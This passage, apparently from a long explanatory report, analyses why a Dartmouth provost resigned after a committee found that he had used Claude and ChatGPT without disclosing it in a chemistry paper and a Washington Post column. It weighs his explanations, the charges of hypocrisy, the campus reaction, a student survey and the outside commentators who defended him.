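But the prompts go well beyond copyediting. Fixing code and producing figures are part of the scientific work, and a colleague who did either for a paper would normally expect at least an acknowledgement. The prompt about the response is also hard to reconcile with an author using software only to polish his own draft, since two LLMs appear to have each produced a version for him to choose from. The response was probably a letter to the reviewers, so it doesn't show who first drafted the paper.

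The committee quoted these prompts without Claude's replies, so readers can see what kinds of help Schnell requested but not how many of the published sentences came from Claude. "Substantially edit" is the committee's judgment after reading logs that the public has not seen.

### The journal's rule and his explanations

The committee found that the publisher's policies required authors to disclose this kind of AI use when Schnell submitted the paper and when the journal accepted and published it. He did not disclose any AI use at submission or publication.

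Schnell emailed Beilock an explanation on 22 September, the day after the student newspaper published its investigation and three days before she convened the committee. He said he had relied on author instructions from before 2025 and had revised the article "without checking the new instructions to the authors". He added that the new instructions required disclosure only if authors used AI to develop a paper, make "substantive edits" or translate. "This wasn't the case", he wrote, "but a disclosure would have been the best approach."

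In that email, Schnell said that he did not know about the rule and that it did not cover what he had done. The committee disputed both defences. It found no support for his statement that the publisher had begun requiring disclosure only in 2025, and traced the requirement back to at least 2023. It also had logs of Claude substantially editing the manuscript, which is hard to distinguish from the "substantive edits" that Schnell agreed an author must disclose.

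Even if Schnell had been right about 2025, that would only have excused the missing disclosure, because the paper came out in September 2026 and authors have to follow a journal's current instructions. A busy provost who had published for decades could easily have failed to reread the guidelines. That would explain the missing disclosure on 16 September, but not what he told the journal three weeks later.

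On 6 October, after the committee had started work, Schnell emailed *ChemSystemsChem* about his use of AI. He mentioned ChatGPT but not Claude. He wrote that he had used ChatGPT for "language refinement" and to improve the exposition, to review Python code and its documentation, and to check that the manuscript, supporting information and figures were consistent.

His descriptions differed according to whom he was writing to:

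| Date in 2026 | Recipient | Schnell's description of his AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September | The student newspaper, about his writing in general | Language refinement, copyediting, clarity, organization and efficiency |
| 22 September | Beilock, about the chemistry paper | No development of the paper with AI, no substantive edits and no translation |
| 6 October | *ChemSystemsChem*, about the same paper | ChatGPT for language, exposition, code review and consistency checks |

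The email to the journal was the fullest of the three and the first in which he mentioned code, for which he deserves some credit. But it was incomplete because it left out Claude, one of the two tools and the one whose logs the committee had read. The committee recorded the omission without suggesting a motive. He may have forgotten which tool did what, or thought that naming one LLM was enough. He could also have had a reason to leave Claude out, but the email alone isn't enough to tell.

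The committee did not mention any reply from the journal, or any correction to the paper, in its account of this case.

### The newspaper's rule

The second violation involved the *Post* column about AI cheating. Semafor reported in August that the newspaper requires guest writers to confirm that a submission was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software". The committee concluded that Schnell had clearly broken this policy by not telling the newspaper that he had used AI.

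This rule is much stricter than the journal's. Chemists may use AI on a paper for *ChemSystemsChem* if they disclose it to the journal, but a guest columnist who has used AI at all cannot accurately give the confirmation the *Post* asks for. Read literally, "editing software" would even rule out an ordinary grammar checker.

Schnell had already told Semafor that he used ChatGPT to refine some arguments and check the grammar, a use that the *Post*'s rule excluded. Even if that account is completely accurate, the column broke the rule, so this finding does not depend on Pangram's score of 100%, on who wrote the first draft or on the logs that Schnell withheld from the committee. It is probably the most secure finding in the report, although it is also consistent with quite light use of AI.

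Other newspapers would have judged the same conduct differently. *The New York Times* prohibits AI in "developing and drafting guest essays", which might allow a grammar check. The *Financial Times* prohibits AI in the writing process. Paul Gigot, who runs the opinion pages of *The Wall Street Journal*, defended Stanley Druckenmiller's AI-written piece and called AI "a fact of modern life". Gigot cared whether a contribution reflected the author's original argument and whether the author had the standing to make it. Schnell, a provost writing about universities, would have had a good case under that test.

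The *Post* does not seem to have enforced its rule very actively, at least in August. Pangram had flagged 17 of the paper's recent guest articles as partly or wholly AI-written, and a *Post* spokesperson pointed Semafor to the policy without commenting on the articles. The *Financial Times* was more open in a similar case, adding a note to the column whose author had used AI to shorten it. The Associated Press's account of Schnell's resignation, which ABC News ran on 29 October, mentions no such note or correction on his column.

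### Why the committee's count seems to change

The committee wrote in the summary of its report that Schnell had violated "at least one publication's" AI requirement, but further on it counted "at least two instances". The statements look inconsistent, and quoting only the first few words of the summary understates the finding.

The rest of the same sentence likely explains this, since the committee lists the violation of a national newspaper's policy separately there. On this reading, the "at least one" publication is *ChemSystemsChem*, and the *Post* is the second. Beilock quoted the whole sentence in Dartmouth's message announcing the resignation.

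The committee had looked closely at only some of Schnell's writings and did not present its count of "at least" two as the final total.

### Was he honest about it?

Beilock had asked whether Schnell was honest about his AI use. The committee answered in its summary that he "was not forthcoming", a more careful phrase than "dishonest", because a person can fail to be forthcoming by leaving things out without lying.

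The evidence about the chemistry paper fits that wording. In every account he gave after August, Schnell admitted to using AI. But he told the president that the paper had involved no substantive edits, and he told the journal about ChatGPT but not Claude. He also told the president that the disclosure rule was newer than the committee found it to be, which could have been an honest mistake about a date. Omitting Claude seems more serious to me, because he was writing to correct the record and knew that people were examining his use of AI.

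The committee also described Schnell's conduct during the review as "insufficient cooperation". He gave it his Dartmouth laptop but did not provide the logs it requested from the personal LLM accounts he had used for his academic and public writing. He was not available to meet at the time the committee requested, and he did not propose another.

### The three Dartmouth policies

The committee concluded that Schnell "fell short of the standards" in three policies. This wording is again careful, since Beilock had asked whether his AI use would be a "violation". The committee was giving an opinion on his conduct that the president had requested, not deciding a disciplinary case.

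Dartmouth's *Code of Ethical Conduct* is the broadest of the three. In it, Dartmouth asks trustees, faculty, staff and student employees to know the college's policies, report breaches and nurture a culture of "integrity, quality, trust, openness" and respect. The code's introduction also commits Dartmouth to "standards of fairness, honesty, and respect for the rights of others". These values are general, and a person can fall short of openness without breaking any specific rule about AI. The finding that Schnell was not forthcoming is directly relevant to this code.

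The Academic Honor Principle is Dartmouth's code of academic honesty. Palmer treated the rule that students must acknowledge AI in their coursework as part of the principle, and reported that students and faculty had accused Schnell of violating it. The rule covers students' coursework rather than a provost's journal articles, but the comparison is natural because Schnell had not told his publishers about AI help. By including the principle, the committee measured the college's chief academic officer by Dartmouth's standard for undergraduates.

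The third is the *Policy on Expectations for Professionalism for Faculty, Non-Faculty Academics, and Staff* (2021) of the Geisel School of Medicine, Dartmouth's medical school. It applied to Schnell through his faculty appointment there, which Dartmouth (2025) had announced. The school first posted the policy in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT came out, and last modified the page in January 2025. As its title indicates, the policy covers professional conduct in general.

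### Missing evidence and objections to the review

The committee acknowledged that its fact-finding was limited and that information held by Schnell might have added to its findings. The most important gap is that it never saw the logs from his personal accounts. These presumably included his ChatGPT logs, because Schnell said he had used ChatGPT on both the column and the chemistry paper, while the LLM that Dartmouth supplied was Claude.

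Those logs could have settled whether Schnell or ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the column, which Pangram could not do. The committee was entitled to report that Schnell refused to hand them over, but his refusal is not evidence of how he wrote the column. People put all sorts of private things into a personal chatbot account, and someone with attorneys may refuse to hand one over whatever it contains.

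Schnell and the committee never met, so the committee did not have his answers to obvious questions about the logs, such as why he had named only ChatGPT to the journal. The report includes his side through his emails to Beilock and the journal, but he wrote them before the committee published its findings. The Associated Press's story on the resignation contains no objection from him or his attorneys to how the committee worked.

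The College Fix's *Provost resigned after probe over AI use* (2026) reported that other scholars objected that Dartmouth had lacked clear rules. One asked, "Who can hang a man in the wild, wild west", and considered that an accurate description of AI in higher education. The objection somewhat weakens the finding on Dartmouth's policies, at least on the two that set out general values, because the college had left AI rules for students largely to individual instructors and its guidelines for employees were only "general best practices".

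It affects the findings about the journal and the newspaper much less, because both had their own written rules. The committee found that the journal's publisher had required disclosure for about three years. Schnell had told Beilock that disclosure would have been best.

In *Dartmouth Sacrifices Its Provost to the AI Panic* (2026), published in the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, Anne Hendershott objected that Schnell's critics cared only about the presence of AI and not about what it did. She compared his use of it to the work of her own copy editor, who corrected her grammar and revised some of her sentences. She is right that nothing made public suggests that AI supplied Schnell's scientific expertise. But the committee did ask what the AI had done, and found that its work on the chemistry paper included code and figures, which few copy editors would work on.

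## Did his own AI use contradict his warnings?

Hollingsworth's Associated Press report on the resignation, published on 29 October, contrasted Schnell's AI use with his warnings in its first sentence. She wrote that a faculty committee had found he used AI "to shape his writing", including in a *Washington Post* column on AI cheating. The summary under the headline on ABC News also mentioned both. Hollingsworth did not call him a hypocrite, but readers would probably infer it, since most would assume that a column on AI cheating told people not to use AI. But the line that reporters quoted from the column was a proposal about what degrees should certify.

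In China, *谈AI作弊却用AI代笔，AI“诞生地”达特茅斯学院教务长辞职* (林, 2026) put the contrast in its headline, which begins, roughly, "Discusses AI cheating but has AI ghostwrite". The ghostwriting claim goes further than the evidence. The committee found that Schnell had used AI to "meaningfully alter" his writing, but it never saw the chat logs that might have shown who drafted the column. The article also gave the column's title as, roughly, "Universities still aren't fighting AI cheating hard enough", which resembles the wording in the column's web address and makes Schnell sound as if he were demanding a crackdown. The website of the newspaper *China Youth Daily* ran the same text under a plainer headline about the resignation, *AI“诞生地”达特茅斯学院教务长辞职* (2026).

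Some American outlets left the cheating out of their headlines but simplified the story in other ways. Williams (2026), writing for a Fox station in Washington, linked the resignation to an AI detector in *Dartmouth provost resigns after AI detector flags his writing*, although the committee had not used one. Palmer's October report for Inside Higher Ed opened with the committee's findings instead of the irony, but according to the line under its headline, Schnell had "overused" AI. The committee's summary covered altered writing, missing disclosures and candour, and made no finding on how much AI is too much.

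By late November some writers attributed the inconsistency to others rather than to Schnell. Hendershott thought Dartmouth was inconsistent because it had promoted AI for years and then made "a scapegoat" of its provost for using it as an editor. Palmer (2026), in *What’s Really Fueling Higher Ed’s AI “Witch Hunt”?*, wrote that academics in general have not agreed on where acceptable AI help ends and dishonesty begins.

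People who call Schnell a hypocrite may mean that he used AI while telling students to avoid it, that he hid AI help while asking for degrees that would reveal it, or that he was held to looser rules than students were. The evidence is much stronger for some of these charges than for others.

### Did he warn students off AI?

There is little sign that Schnell wanted students to avoid AI. His proposal included work done with AI among the things a degree should record, and he had defended the deal that gave every student access to Claude. Dartmouth's 2025 report on AI, which the provost's office posted, described the college as the institution best placed to become "an AI-native university".

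He came closer to a warning in an essay for the *National Catholic Register*, which Cowan summarised in *How AI Could Drive an Educational Renaissance*. Schnell argued that AI had exposed old problems in education, with schools rewarding performance over understanding, fluency over depth, and polish over real engagement. Yet he told the student newspaper that he used AI for "language refinement" and "improving clarity", which are forms of fluency and polish.

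You can read this in his favour, because if polish was never good evidence of thought, an author loses nothing by letting software supply it. But many readers still take a polished paragraph as a sign that someone thought hard. Schnell had criticized education for encouraging that habit, and an author who uses software to polish prose without saying so benefits from the same habit.

A better version of the charge doesn't depend on what he thought of AI in coursework. Cheating with AI means using it where the rules forbid it, or without the acknowledgement they require. The *Post* did not allow AI in guest columns, and the committee concluded that Schnell had clearly violated its policy. So he appears to have broken a rule about AI while writing about people who do the same.

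How bad that is depends partly on whether he knew the rule. The *Post* requires guest writers to confirm that they have not used AI. Falsely confirming this would be worse than never having read the terms, but Semafor did not report whether the paper asked Schnell or what he answered.

### Did he hide the kind of help he wanted degrees to show?

This charge is much better supported. The Floating Continent pointed out that the column carried only Schnell's name. The public learned that ChatGPT was involved only when Semafor published its analysis 17 days after the column.

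The timing of the chemistry paper is even more awkward. *ChemSystemsChem* published it on 16 September, three weeks after Semafor had made his use of AI public. By then he knew people cared how he wrote. The paper may already have been in production, and a busy author can forget about a manuscript after submitting it. Still, authors can usually ask a journal to add a note, and he didn't write to the journal until 6 October, after the committee had started work.

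"Hid" may be too strong. When reporters asked about the column and about his email to the student newspaper, Schnell admitted both times that he had used AI. If he had been determined to conceal it, he could have denied it, and a detector score alone would not have proved him wrong. The committee's phrase, "not forthcoming", fits better. Whether he forgot to disclose his AI use or kept it secret hardly mattered to readers in August, because they weren't told about it.

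It is harder to decide whether the silence contradicted the column, because Schnell's proposal was about degrees, not bylines. But the reason he gave for separating unaided work from AI-assisted work was that employers can no longer tell them apart. Readers of a provost's column have a similar problem, because they can't tell from the finished text how much of the reasoning and wording came from the provost. If this is bad for employers, Schnell needed a reason to think it was fine for his readers.

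Schnell could have answered that an employer is hiring a person, while a newspaper reader only wants an argument. That is a decent defense of the column, but it works less well for a provost whose own writing serves as an example to others. Schnell had accepted that role before he took office, when he said that a provost should keep up some scholarship as a "role model".

Beilock relied on the same idea when she announced his resignation, writing that it was critical for leaders to "model the transparency and human judgment that we expect from our students and scholars". She listed transparency first, and using AI does not in itself violate it. Judging by that statement, her complaint was closer to the charge about disclosure than to the one about his warnings to students.

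### Did students face stricter rules?

The fullest statement of the double-standard argument is "AI for Me, but Not for Thee". Warner published it on 24 September, three days after the student newspaper's investigation and before the committee existed.

Warner argued that Schnell "no longer appears to write" his opinion pieces and academic articles. He based this partly on Pangram's results, though he cautioned that small changes to a text can flip them from 100% AI to 100% human. It mattered more to him that Schnell did not deny using AI to produce text and then vouching for it as his own. Schnell said he was fully responsible for any text he signed. Warner replied, "Indeed, but he didn't write that text." He thought Schnell had at best replaced writing with "AI-assisted text generation", and that the 100% scores suggested he might have gone further, towards fully automated text.

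Warner summarised an opinion piece by Eli Moyse, a senior who called Schnell's conduct an "insult" and wanted him fired. Warner himself said that a student who produced text with AI and didn't disclose it would land in "some significant measure of trouble". He also cited Jeff Sharlet, a Dartmouth writing professor, who had written in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* in July that his students "hate" AI even as they feel compelled to use it.

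Warner still thought Schnell might be "on solid ground", because Beilock had just published an essay asking for more AI at Dartmouth. He called her position on teaching students to use AI "very sensible". She convened the committee the next day.

Part of this argument is weak, because a score of 100% is poor evidence that writing was fully automated. The Notre Dame researchers found that Pangram also flags most human abstracts that an LLM has reworded. Warner's own caution about the detector should have made him more careful here. His title is also slightly inaccurate, since Schnell and Beilock were willing to let students use AI too, as long as they followed their professors' rules and disclosed it.

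The comparison with students is stronger. Under Kotz, the provost's office announced the college's guidance in Dartmouth's *Generative AI in the classroom*, and individual professors decided how much AI to allow. By 2026 students also had to acknowledge any generative AI they used in coursework. As its title indicates, the guidance was for the classroom, so the specific rules for Schnell as an author came from his publishers.

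| Type of writing | Could the writer use AI? | What did the writer have to disclose? |
|---|---|---|
| Coursework at Dartmouth | It depended on the instructor | Any generative AI used to complete the work |
| A paper in *ChemSystemsChem* | Yes, with disclosure | AI help such as substantive editing |
| A guest column in the *Post* | No | The writer had to confirm that no AI was involved |

The written rules that applied to Schnell were no looser than those for students. The journal's rule was much like the college's rule for coursework, and the newspaper's was stricter than the rules in any course that allowed AI. Warner was right that a student who had ChatGPT refine the arguments in an essay without disclosing it would have broken the college's rule, even if the professor had no objection to AI. The penalty would presumably depend on the case.

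Schnell did have more freedom in his everyday writing. His September email to the student newspaper was not a submission to a publisher, so neither publisher's AI rule applied. He did not explain how he had written it until the reporters asked. A student who handed in the same paragraphs for credit would have had to acknowledge the AI help at the start. In the survey of chief academic officers that Palmer cited, 71% said they, too, used AI in their work.

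He was also less likely than a student to get caught, at least until this summer. A professor reads an essay partly to judge what the student can do, and can call the student in to talk about it. Newspaper editors have less reason to test a contributor that way, and a provost's title probably makes them more trusting. Without Semafor's analysis, quite possibly nobody would have asked Schnell about the column.

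Once the college did investigate, the comparison with students became less favourable to him. He faced no formal penalty under the Academic Honor Principle because the committee was not deciding a disciplinary case. But Beilock published the findings and named him, whereas colleges normally keep a student's disciplinary case private.

### What he said in reply

In the statements reporters quoted, Schnell defended his authorship but did not address the comparison with students. He told Semafor, "I wrote this essay based on my own thinking", and said he then used ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments" and check for grammatical errors.

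Schnell gave The Dartmouth much the same account. He wrote that he decided "what appears in the final text" and that AI was not a "substitute" for his own "intellectual judgment or authorship".

Many people would accept this idea of authorship, in which the wording comes second. But using ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments" is different from using it to check grammar, because Schnell said the arguments came from his own thinking. If ChatGPT improved an argument itself, and not just its phrasing, then it contributed to the substance of the column. He may have meant only that it tightened some sentences.

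His defence also does little to address the charge about disclosure. If every idea in the column was his and he approved every word, he would have a good claim to be its author, but he would still have owed the *Post* a truthful answer about AI.

The Floating Continent found it "astonishing" that Schnell had used an LLM on an email insisting that he did not rely on LLMs too much. This was consistent with his own account of authorship, because the email contained his thoughts. But the email was about how he used AI in his writing, so he should obviously have mentioned that he had used AI on this one too. He did not, and the reporters found out with a detector.

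### A column is not coursework

The best argument for Schnell is that students and provosts write for different purposes. A history professor sets an essay on the causes of the First World War so that students learn to build an argument and she can see whether they have. A student who hands the hard part to ChatGPT misses the practice and makes the essay an unreliable test. Schnell wasn't practising or being graded when he wrote in the *Post*. His readers presumably wanted to know whether his idea about degrees was any good, and using software to tidy the prose doesn't make an idea worse.

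Stanley Druckenmiller, the investor who defended his own AI-written column in August, compared writing with AI to using a calculator for maths problems. The comparison is helpful because we stop children from using calculators while they learn arithmetic but accept accountants using them. Hendershott made a related distinction between "outsourcing thought" and "refining expression", and considered Schnell's AI use to be the second, harmless kind.

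Some students were already applying similar reasoning to their own work. In a May op-ed for the student newspaper, *Learning is inconvenient so is changing how we do it*, Taneja (2026) argued that a college should preserve rigor but need not preserve its old methods. Taneja wrote that a skill that really requires "demonstrated human mastery" should be tested "in an exam room without a laptop". This is close to Schnell's proposal, and someone who holds that view can use AI at work without contradicting it.

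So a provost can use AI and still object when students use it to avoid doing an exercise. I think that answers the simplest form of the hypocrisy charge, but the defense fits the column better than the chemistry paper. As Palmer wrote in November, academics have for decades used written work to measure a scholar's depth and originality. A journal article contributes to knowledge, but other scholars also judge its author by it. Schnell had published at least 30 pieces in about 15 months while doing a demanding job. Anyone impressed by that output would have had good reason to want to know how much help he had.

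The bigger gap concerns disclosure. The difference between coursework and columns may excuse Schnell's use of AI, but not his failure to disclose it. The college required students to acknowledge any generative AI they used, even in courses where the professor had allowed it, so the rule did more than protect the learning exercise. In those courses, the acknowledgement lets the professor know what she is reading, and a newspaper editor or a journal's readers can want the same thing.

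The calculator comparison fails on the same point. An accountant doesn't have to mention using a calculator because everyone assumes it, but readers of opinion pages in August 2026 could not assume that a writer had used AI. Pangram had classified most of Semafor's guest columns as entirely human-written, and the *Post* told its contributors not to use AI at all.

Palmer reported that fear of bias against AI-assisted work, fed by the lack of agreed standards, discourages many faculty from disclosing their use of AI. There is no public evidence that Schnell had this fear, and it would explain his silence at the *Post* better than his silence at the journal. The journal allowed AI help, so disclosing it there would have carried very little risk. The *Post* probably would not have run his column if he had given it the explanation he later gave Semafor.

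## How did Dartmouth's students and faculty respond?

Within days of the student newspaper's investigation, some students and professors wanted Schnell fired. By the time he resigned, faculty leaders were about to hold a vote of no confidence in him. It is hard to say how many people agreed with them. Two Dartmouth researchers surveyed more than a thousand of the college's students that summer, but the survey was about AI in education, not the provost.

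### Students before the resignation

Eli Moyse, the senior who called Schnell's conduct an "insult", made his demand in an opinion piece that had appeared by 24 September, three days after the newspaper's investigation. Five days later, Palmer reported that "some students and faculty" were calling for Schnell's firing, a phrase that does not specify how many.

Palmer's two reports describe somewhat different complaints. In September she wrote that students and faculty were pushing back against "a perceived double standard in the college's AI use policies", which is partly a criticism of the college. In October she reported that critics said Schnell himself had violated the honor code and should be fired. Replacing him might satisfy those critics, but it would do little for anyone who thought the college's rules were unfair.

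The committee later gave the honor-code argument some support, but it did not endorse the demand for his dismissal.

### Professors before the resignation

Many professors already had a grievance against the provost's office over the Anthropic deal, so some of the anger in September probably predated the affair. But the office's 2025 survey had shown that not all faculty were hostile to AI.

According to Palmer, Beilock convened the committee "in response to the outcry". She did so four days after the student newspaper's investigation, whereas Semafor's analysis had been public for a month without leading to a review. The newspaper had evidence on nine pieces instead of one. It also published when students were back for the autumn term, and many would have been away in August.

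Beilock had chosen the four professors on the committee, so they did not represent their colleagues as an elected body would. Dartmouth's list of members includes two alumni, David Kotz and Odette Harris, but no current students, although students had been among the first to complain.

The fullest published defence of Schnell came from someone outside the college, Hendershott. Professors who sympathised with him had reasons to keep quiet, since speaking up would have meant defending a senior administrator over undisclosed AI use and might have raised questions about their own writing.

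### The October discussion

Beilock titled her September message about the review "A Review and a Community Conversation on AI". The conversation was probably the October discussion at the Hanover Inn. In her published letter announcing the resignation, she wrote that nearly 400 people had come to discuss AI in higher education and "grapple with difficult questions".

The host presented the event as a discussion of AI in general rather than a hearing on Schnell. The turnout suggests many people cared about the subject, but it doesn't show which side they took. Dartmouth has around 4,400 undergraduates, plus graduate students, faculty and staff, so most of the campus was not there.

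### The planned no-confidence vote

A vote of no confidence is a formal statement by faculty that a leader should go. It is usually non-binding, so Schnell could have lost the vote and legally stayed in his job. But a provost needs professors to cooperate on budgets, hiring and the curriculum, and would find it hard to carry on after a heavy defeat.

Palmer wrote that the vote was to come "from faculty leaders" less than two weeks after the resignation, so it was due no later than 10 November. "Faculty leaders" suggests a fairly small representative group rather than a meeting of all professors. The committee's report was due on 21 October, so the voters could have seen its findings if Beilock published it promptly.

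Dartmouth's professors had considered a no-confidence vote before, against Beilock herself. On 1 May 2024 police arrested two professors, the religion scholar Christopher MacEvitt and the historian Annelise Orleck, at a campus protest. On 20 May the Faculty of Arts and Sciences voted to censure Beilock for her response to the protest, on a motion that MacEvitt introduced and Orleck seconded. A supporter of the motion told the broadcaster Connecticut Public (2024) that faculty had considered a no-confidence vote, which would have called for Beilock's resignation, but settled on censure because it was "a lower bar for everybody to embrace".

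The motion to censure the president passed narrowly, by 183 votes to 163, according to *The Dartmouth*'s *Dartmouth faculty votes 183 - 163 to censure Beilock* (2024). It would have tied if ten supporters had switched sides. About 58% of the roughly 600 faculty members voted. About 30% voted for censure, so most professors either opposed the motion or did not vote.

That is a good reason not to guess the result of the vote on Schnell. His critics were using the stronger measure that Beilock's critics had avoided, perhaps because they expected broad support. But a provost is also an easier target than a president, and a small group of faculty leaders could have voted differently from the whole faculty.

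Schnell resigned before the vote. The prospect of a vote may have influenced his decision, but the committee had sent its report to Beilock only the day before, and a provost might well have resigned over its findings alone.

### After the resignation

The first news reports were mostly about the findings. Hughes (2026) covered the story for the *Valley News*, the local daily, in *Dartmouth provost resigns after review finds undisclosed AI use*, and New Hampshire Public Radio carried her report. The main finding in its summary was AI use "without properly disclosing it". The Associated Press story that ABC News ran explained why Schnell had left and quoted Beilock, the committee and Schnell's earlier statements, but it quoted no students or other professors.

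Beilock's letter is the clearest record of the college's official response. She acknowledged that people at Dartmouth had different views on "how and when to incorporate AI" into their work and lives. She called for debate "as we establish shared AI norms" but announced no new rule for administrators or anyone else.

Shared norms would be a change for Dartmouth if put into practice. The college had largely left AI rules for coursework to individual professors and had no detailed standard of its own for a provost's newspaper columns.

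The letter did not mention the Anthropic partnership either, so professors who had objected to the deal, or to how the college made it, still had that complaint after Schnell left. Delmont, the interim provost, hoped to improve communication on campus, which might partly address their complaint.

### What a survey of students found

The best evidence on what Dartmouth students think about AI comes from Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, a working paper from November. They surveyed three groups:

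| Group | Respondents | How the researchers reached them |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth undergraduates | 1,201 | Email, with a $20 gift card for enrolled students |
| Incoming Dartmouth students | 332 | An online survey before they arrived |
| Students at four-year US colleges | 1,003 | The polling company College Pulse's own panel |

The survey ran from June 2026, two months before Schnell's column appeared, into September. All the answers came before the committee's findings and the resignation, and many probably came before anyone had questioned his writing. The survey therefore helps show what students already thought when the affair began, but not how they reacted to it.

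Ninety-two percent of the Dartmouth students agreed or strongly agreed that using AI harms writing skills. The paper's abstract attributes this figure to "students" in general, but the main text specifies Dartmouth students.

If the researchers invited every undergraduate, a little over a quarter responded. The sample was 56% female, against 50% of all Dartmouth students, and 26% international, against 13%. These imbalances matter little for a result this lopsided. Weighting international students by their real share of the student body would lower the percentage who agreed that AI harms writing only to about 91% if every international student in the sample had agreed, and would raise it to about 96% if every domestic student had.

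The students who answered may have had stronger opinions about AI than those who ignored the email, which is a bigger uncertainty. The gift card probably reduced any such difference by attracting some students who didn't care much about the subject. The share of respondents with federal Pell grants, which go to students from lower-income families, also matched the college's average of 21%.

Dartmouth paid for the survey, and the researchers thanked Beilock, among others, for her input and advice. A college that promotes AI would hardly have wanted the 92% figure, so it is unlikely to reflect pressure from Dartmouth. The researchers also said they had used Claude and ChatGPT to arrange tables and build a data dashboard, but not to write the text. This is a good example of the kind of disclosure that Schnell's chemistry paper lacked.

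### Heavy use and suspicion of classmates

The students used AI despite their low opinion of its effect on writing. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon found extensive use, both for tasks that probably help learning, such as making practice quizzes, and for tasks that probably harm it, such as pasting in answers with little thought. Many students felt pressure to use AI on graded take-home work to keep up. This fits Jeff Sharlet's description of his own writing students at Dartmouth.

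Students also reported much more misuse by their peers than by themselves. These reports can't both be accurate, so students must be hiding their own misuse, overestimating their classmates', or both. Either is plausible, because people tend to under-report behaviour they are ashamed of, even in surveys, and a few blatant cases can make cheating look more common than it is.

Even if the suspicion is exaggerated, a student who believes that most classmates are cheating has a reason to cheat too, or at least to resent following the rules. A majority of the Dartmouth students surveyed thought that possible AI cheating was making graded take-home work increasingly unfair. News that the provost had used AI without telling his publishers would probably have angered those students, although the survey did not test this.

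The 92% should not be counted as votes for firing Schnell, because the question was about harm to writing skills, which matters most for people still learning to write. A student could agree with the statement and still think that an established scientist may use ChatGPT on his prose, or that he should have disclosed it but kept his job.

The students did not want Dartmouth to give up on AI either. They said they were largely self-taught and wanted more instruction, in courses and in college-run workshops. Among the Dartmouth respondents, 84% thought AI was changing jobs in the field they hoped to enter rather than eliminating them. Students also valued AI for answering conceptual questions on the spot and for helping them make progress on research projects.

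Their opinions of AI's benefits and harms varied widely by subject, and Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon concluded that the rules should vary too. That makes Beilock's "shared AI norms" harder to write, since a rule that suits a programming course could be wrong for a poetry seminar. A common disclosure rule would be easier to write, because professors can ask students how they used AI whether a course allows a lot of it or almost none.

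## Was the resignation deserved? What outside commentators argued

Beilock said that resigning was Schnell's own decision, and the committee did not recommend disciplining him. Commentators outside Dartmouth argued about whether he had done anything for which a provost should lose his job. His main defender said he had used AI only to edit his work. Other writers, discussing newspapers in general, pointed out that editors have long printed ghostwritten columns. The reply to both arguments is that he should have told his publishers about the AI.

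### Was the AI only an editor?

Hendershott made the fullest case for Schnell in *Crisis* on 30 November. Relying on "his own account", she wrote that he had used AI mainly to make his writing clearer and quicker to produce. She compared the AI to the copy editor of her ninth book, who had pointed out unclear arguments and caught wrong dates, percentages and footnotes. She thought she "might have met a similar fate" if AI had made the same changes.

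Her central claim is narrow. She wrote that nothing in the public record suggests that AI supplied Schnell's "scientific expertise, research findings, or intellectual judgment". The committee quoted Claude logs that support some parts of this claim better than others.

Hendershott's point about expertise is well supported, since the chemistry paper was about reaction rates, which Schnell had studied for most of his career. Her claim about the findings is less certain, because Claude had worked on the paper's code and figures. Although moving a label on a graph doesn't affect the science, fixing a bug in a calculation can change the numbers a paper reports. The committee did not write that any result had changed, so she may well be right about the findings too.

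Her claim about judgment is the weakest. Schnell asked Claude to referee the paper, and in another prompt he asked whether it saw any "scientific issue" that should stop him from submitting. Both are requests for scientific judgment, but a scientist who asks for a second opinion has not handed over the decision, and many scientists ask colleagues the same things. Palfrey (2026), a visiting law professor, wrote in *Academic Writing and AI* that he saw no problem with a scholar asking Claude to comment on an idea, just as he might ask a fellow professor over lunch, though he thought "some degree of disclosure" could make sense even then.

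Hendershott also concluded that the technology had worked "primarily as an editor and not an author". But her own copy editor tracked every change so that she could respond to it, whereas Schnell told Claude to make the corrections and then tell him what it had changed. He evidently meant to check the work, though less closely.

A bigger difference is that publishers usually hire copy editors and so know about them. *ChemSystemsChem* did not know about Claude, although its disclosure rule covered substantive editing.

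Hendershott also charges that Dartmouth made Schnell a scapegoat for its own confusion about AI. The charge has some merit, because the college promoted AI enthusiastically while leaving many of its rules vague, and Beilock asked the committee to examine only Schnell's writing. Most faculty now use AI in some way, as Palmer reported in November, and many hesitate to disclose it, so other Dartmouth authors may have left out disclosures too.

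But according to the committee, Schnell broke his publishers' written rules. The timing also doesn't fit well with the idea that Dartmouth sacrificed him to protect its image. The news broke less than 24 hours before the "AI at 70" conference began. In *What Does AI Leadership Even Mean?*, Rey Agudo (2026), who works at Dartmouth, described the conference as a signature event of Beilock's presidency and wrote that the resignation had "cast an unwelcome pall" over it. A college thinking only of its image would probably have chosen another week, although holding the conference with Schnell still in office would also have been awkward.

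### Does writing in a second language excuse it?

Hendershott mentioned that Schnell speaks and writes in five languages. This suggests a separate defence, which few people have made openly, that a scholar who writes in a second language may fairly use software to get the English right.

It is a reasonable argument. Most leading science journals publish in English, so a researcher who grew up speaking Spanish has to do more work than a native English speaker. Scientists have long paid human editors to correct their English, and an LLM does it faster and for almost nothing. One of Schnell's prompts shows the kind of error he might have wanted help with. He asked Claude about any contradiction "that it would prevent me to submit it", which looks more like the influence of another language than a typing mistake. A journal would want an error like that corrected in a paper, though it doesn't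 matter in a prompt.

The language defence has limits in his case, because he had published in English for many years before ChatGPT existed and could manage without it, even if it took him longer. Language problems also don't explain why he needed help with code and figures.

More importantly, the journal let authors get this help, even with translation, as long as they disclosed it. In the chemistry paper, the disclosure would have taken him a sentence or two.

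*The Washington Post* was stricter and allowed no AI at all. A contributor with money could hire a human editor to polish his English, but one who used ChatGPT to do it would break the rule. Second-language writers can fairly object to that, but the objection would have been more persuasive if Schnell had raised it with the *Post*'s editors before they printed his column.

The blog The Floating Continent came closest to answering the second-language defence directly. It notes that Schnell is not a native English speaker but argues that people who use an LLM should credit it. The post compares LLMs to compilers, which translate human-written code into instructions for a processor. Programmers are responsible for whether their software works, but they don't claim to have written the compiler's output. By the same reasoning, Schnell could take full responsibility for a text and still acknowledge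 that software had supplied some of the wording.

The comparison is inexact because a programmer writes in one language and the compiler produces another, whereas Schnell said he drafted his work himself and then accepted rewordings. Translation between human languages may be a closer match. A novelist is still the author of the English edition of her book, but publishers normally also name the translator in it.

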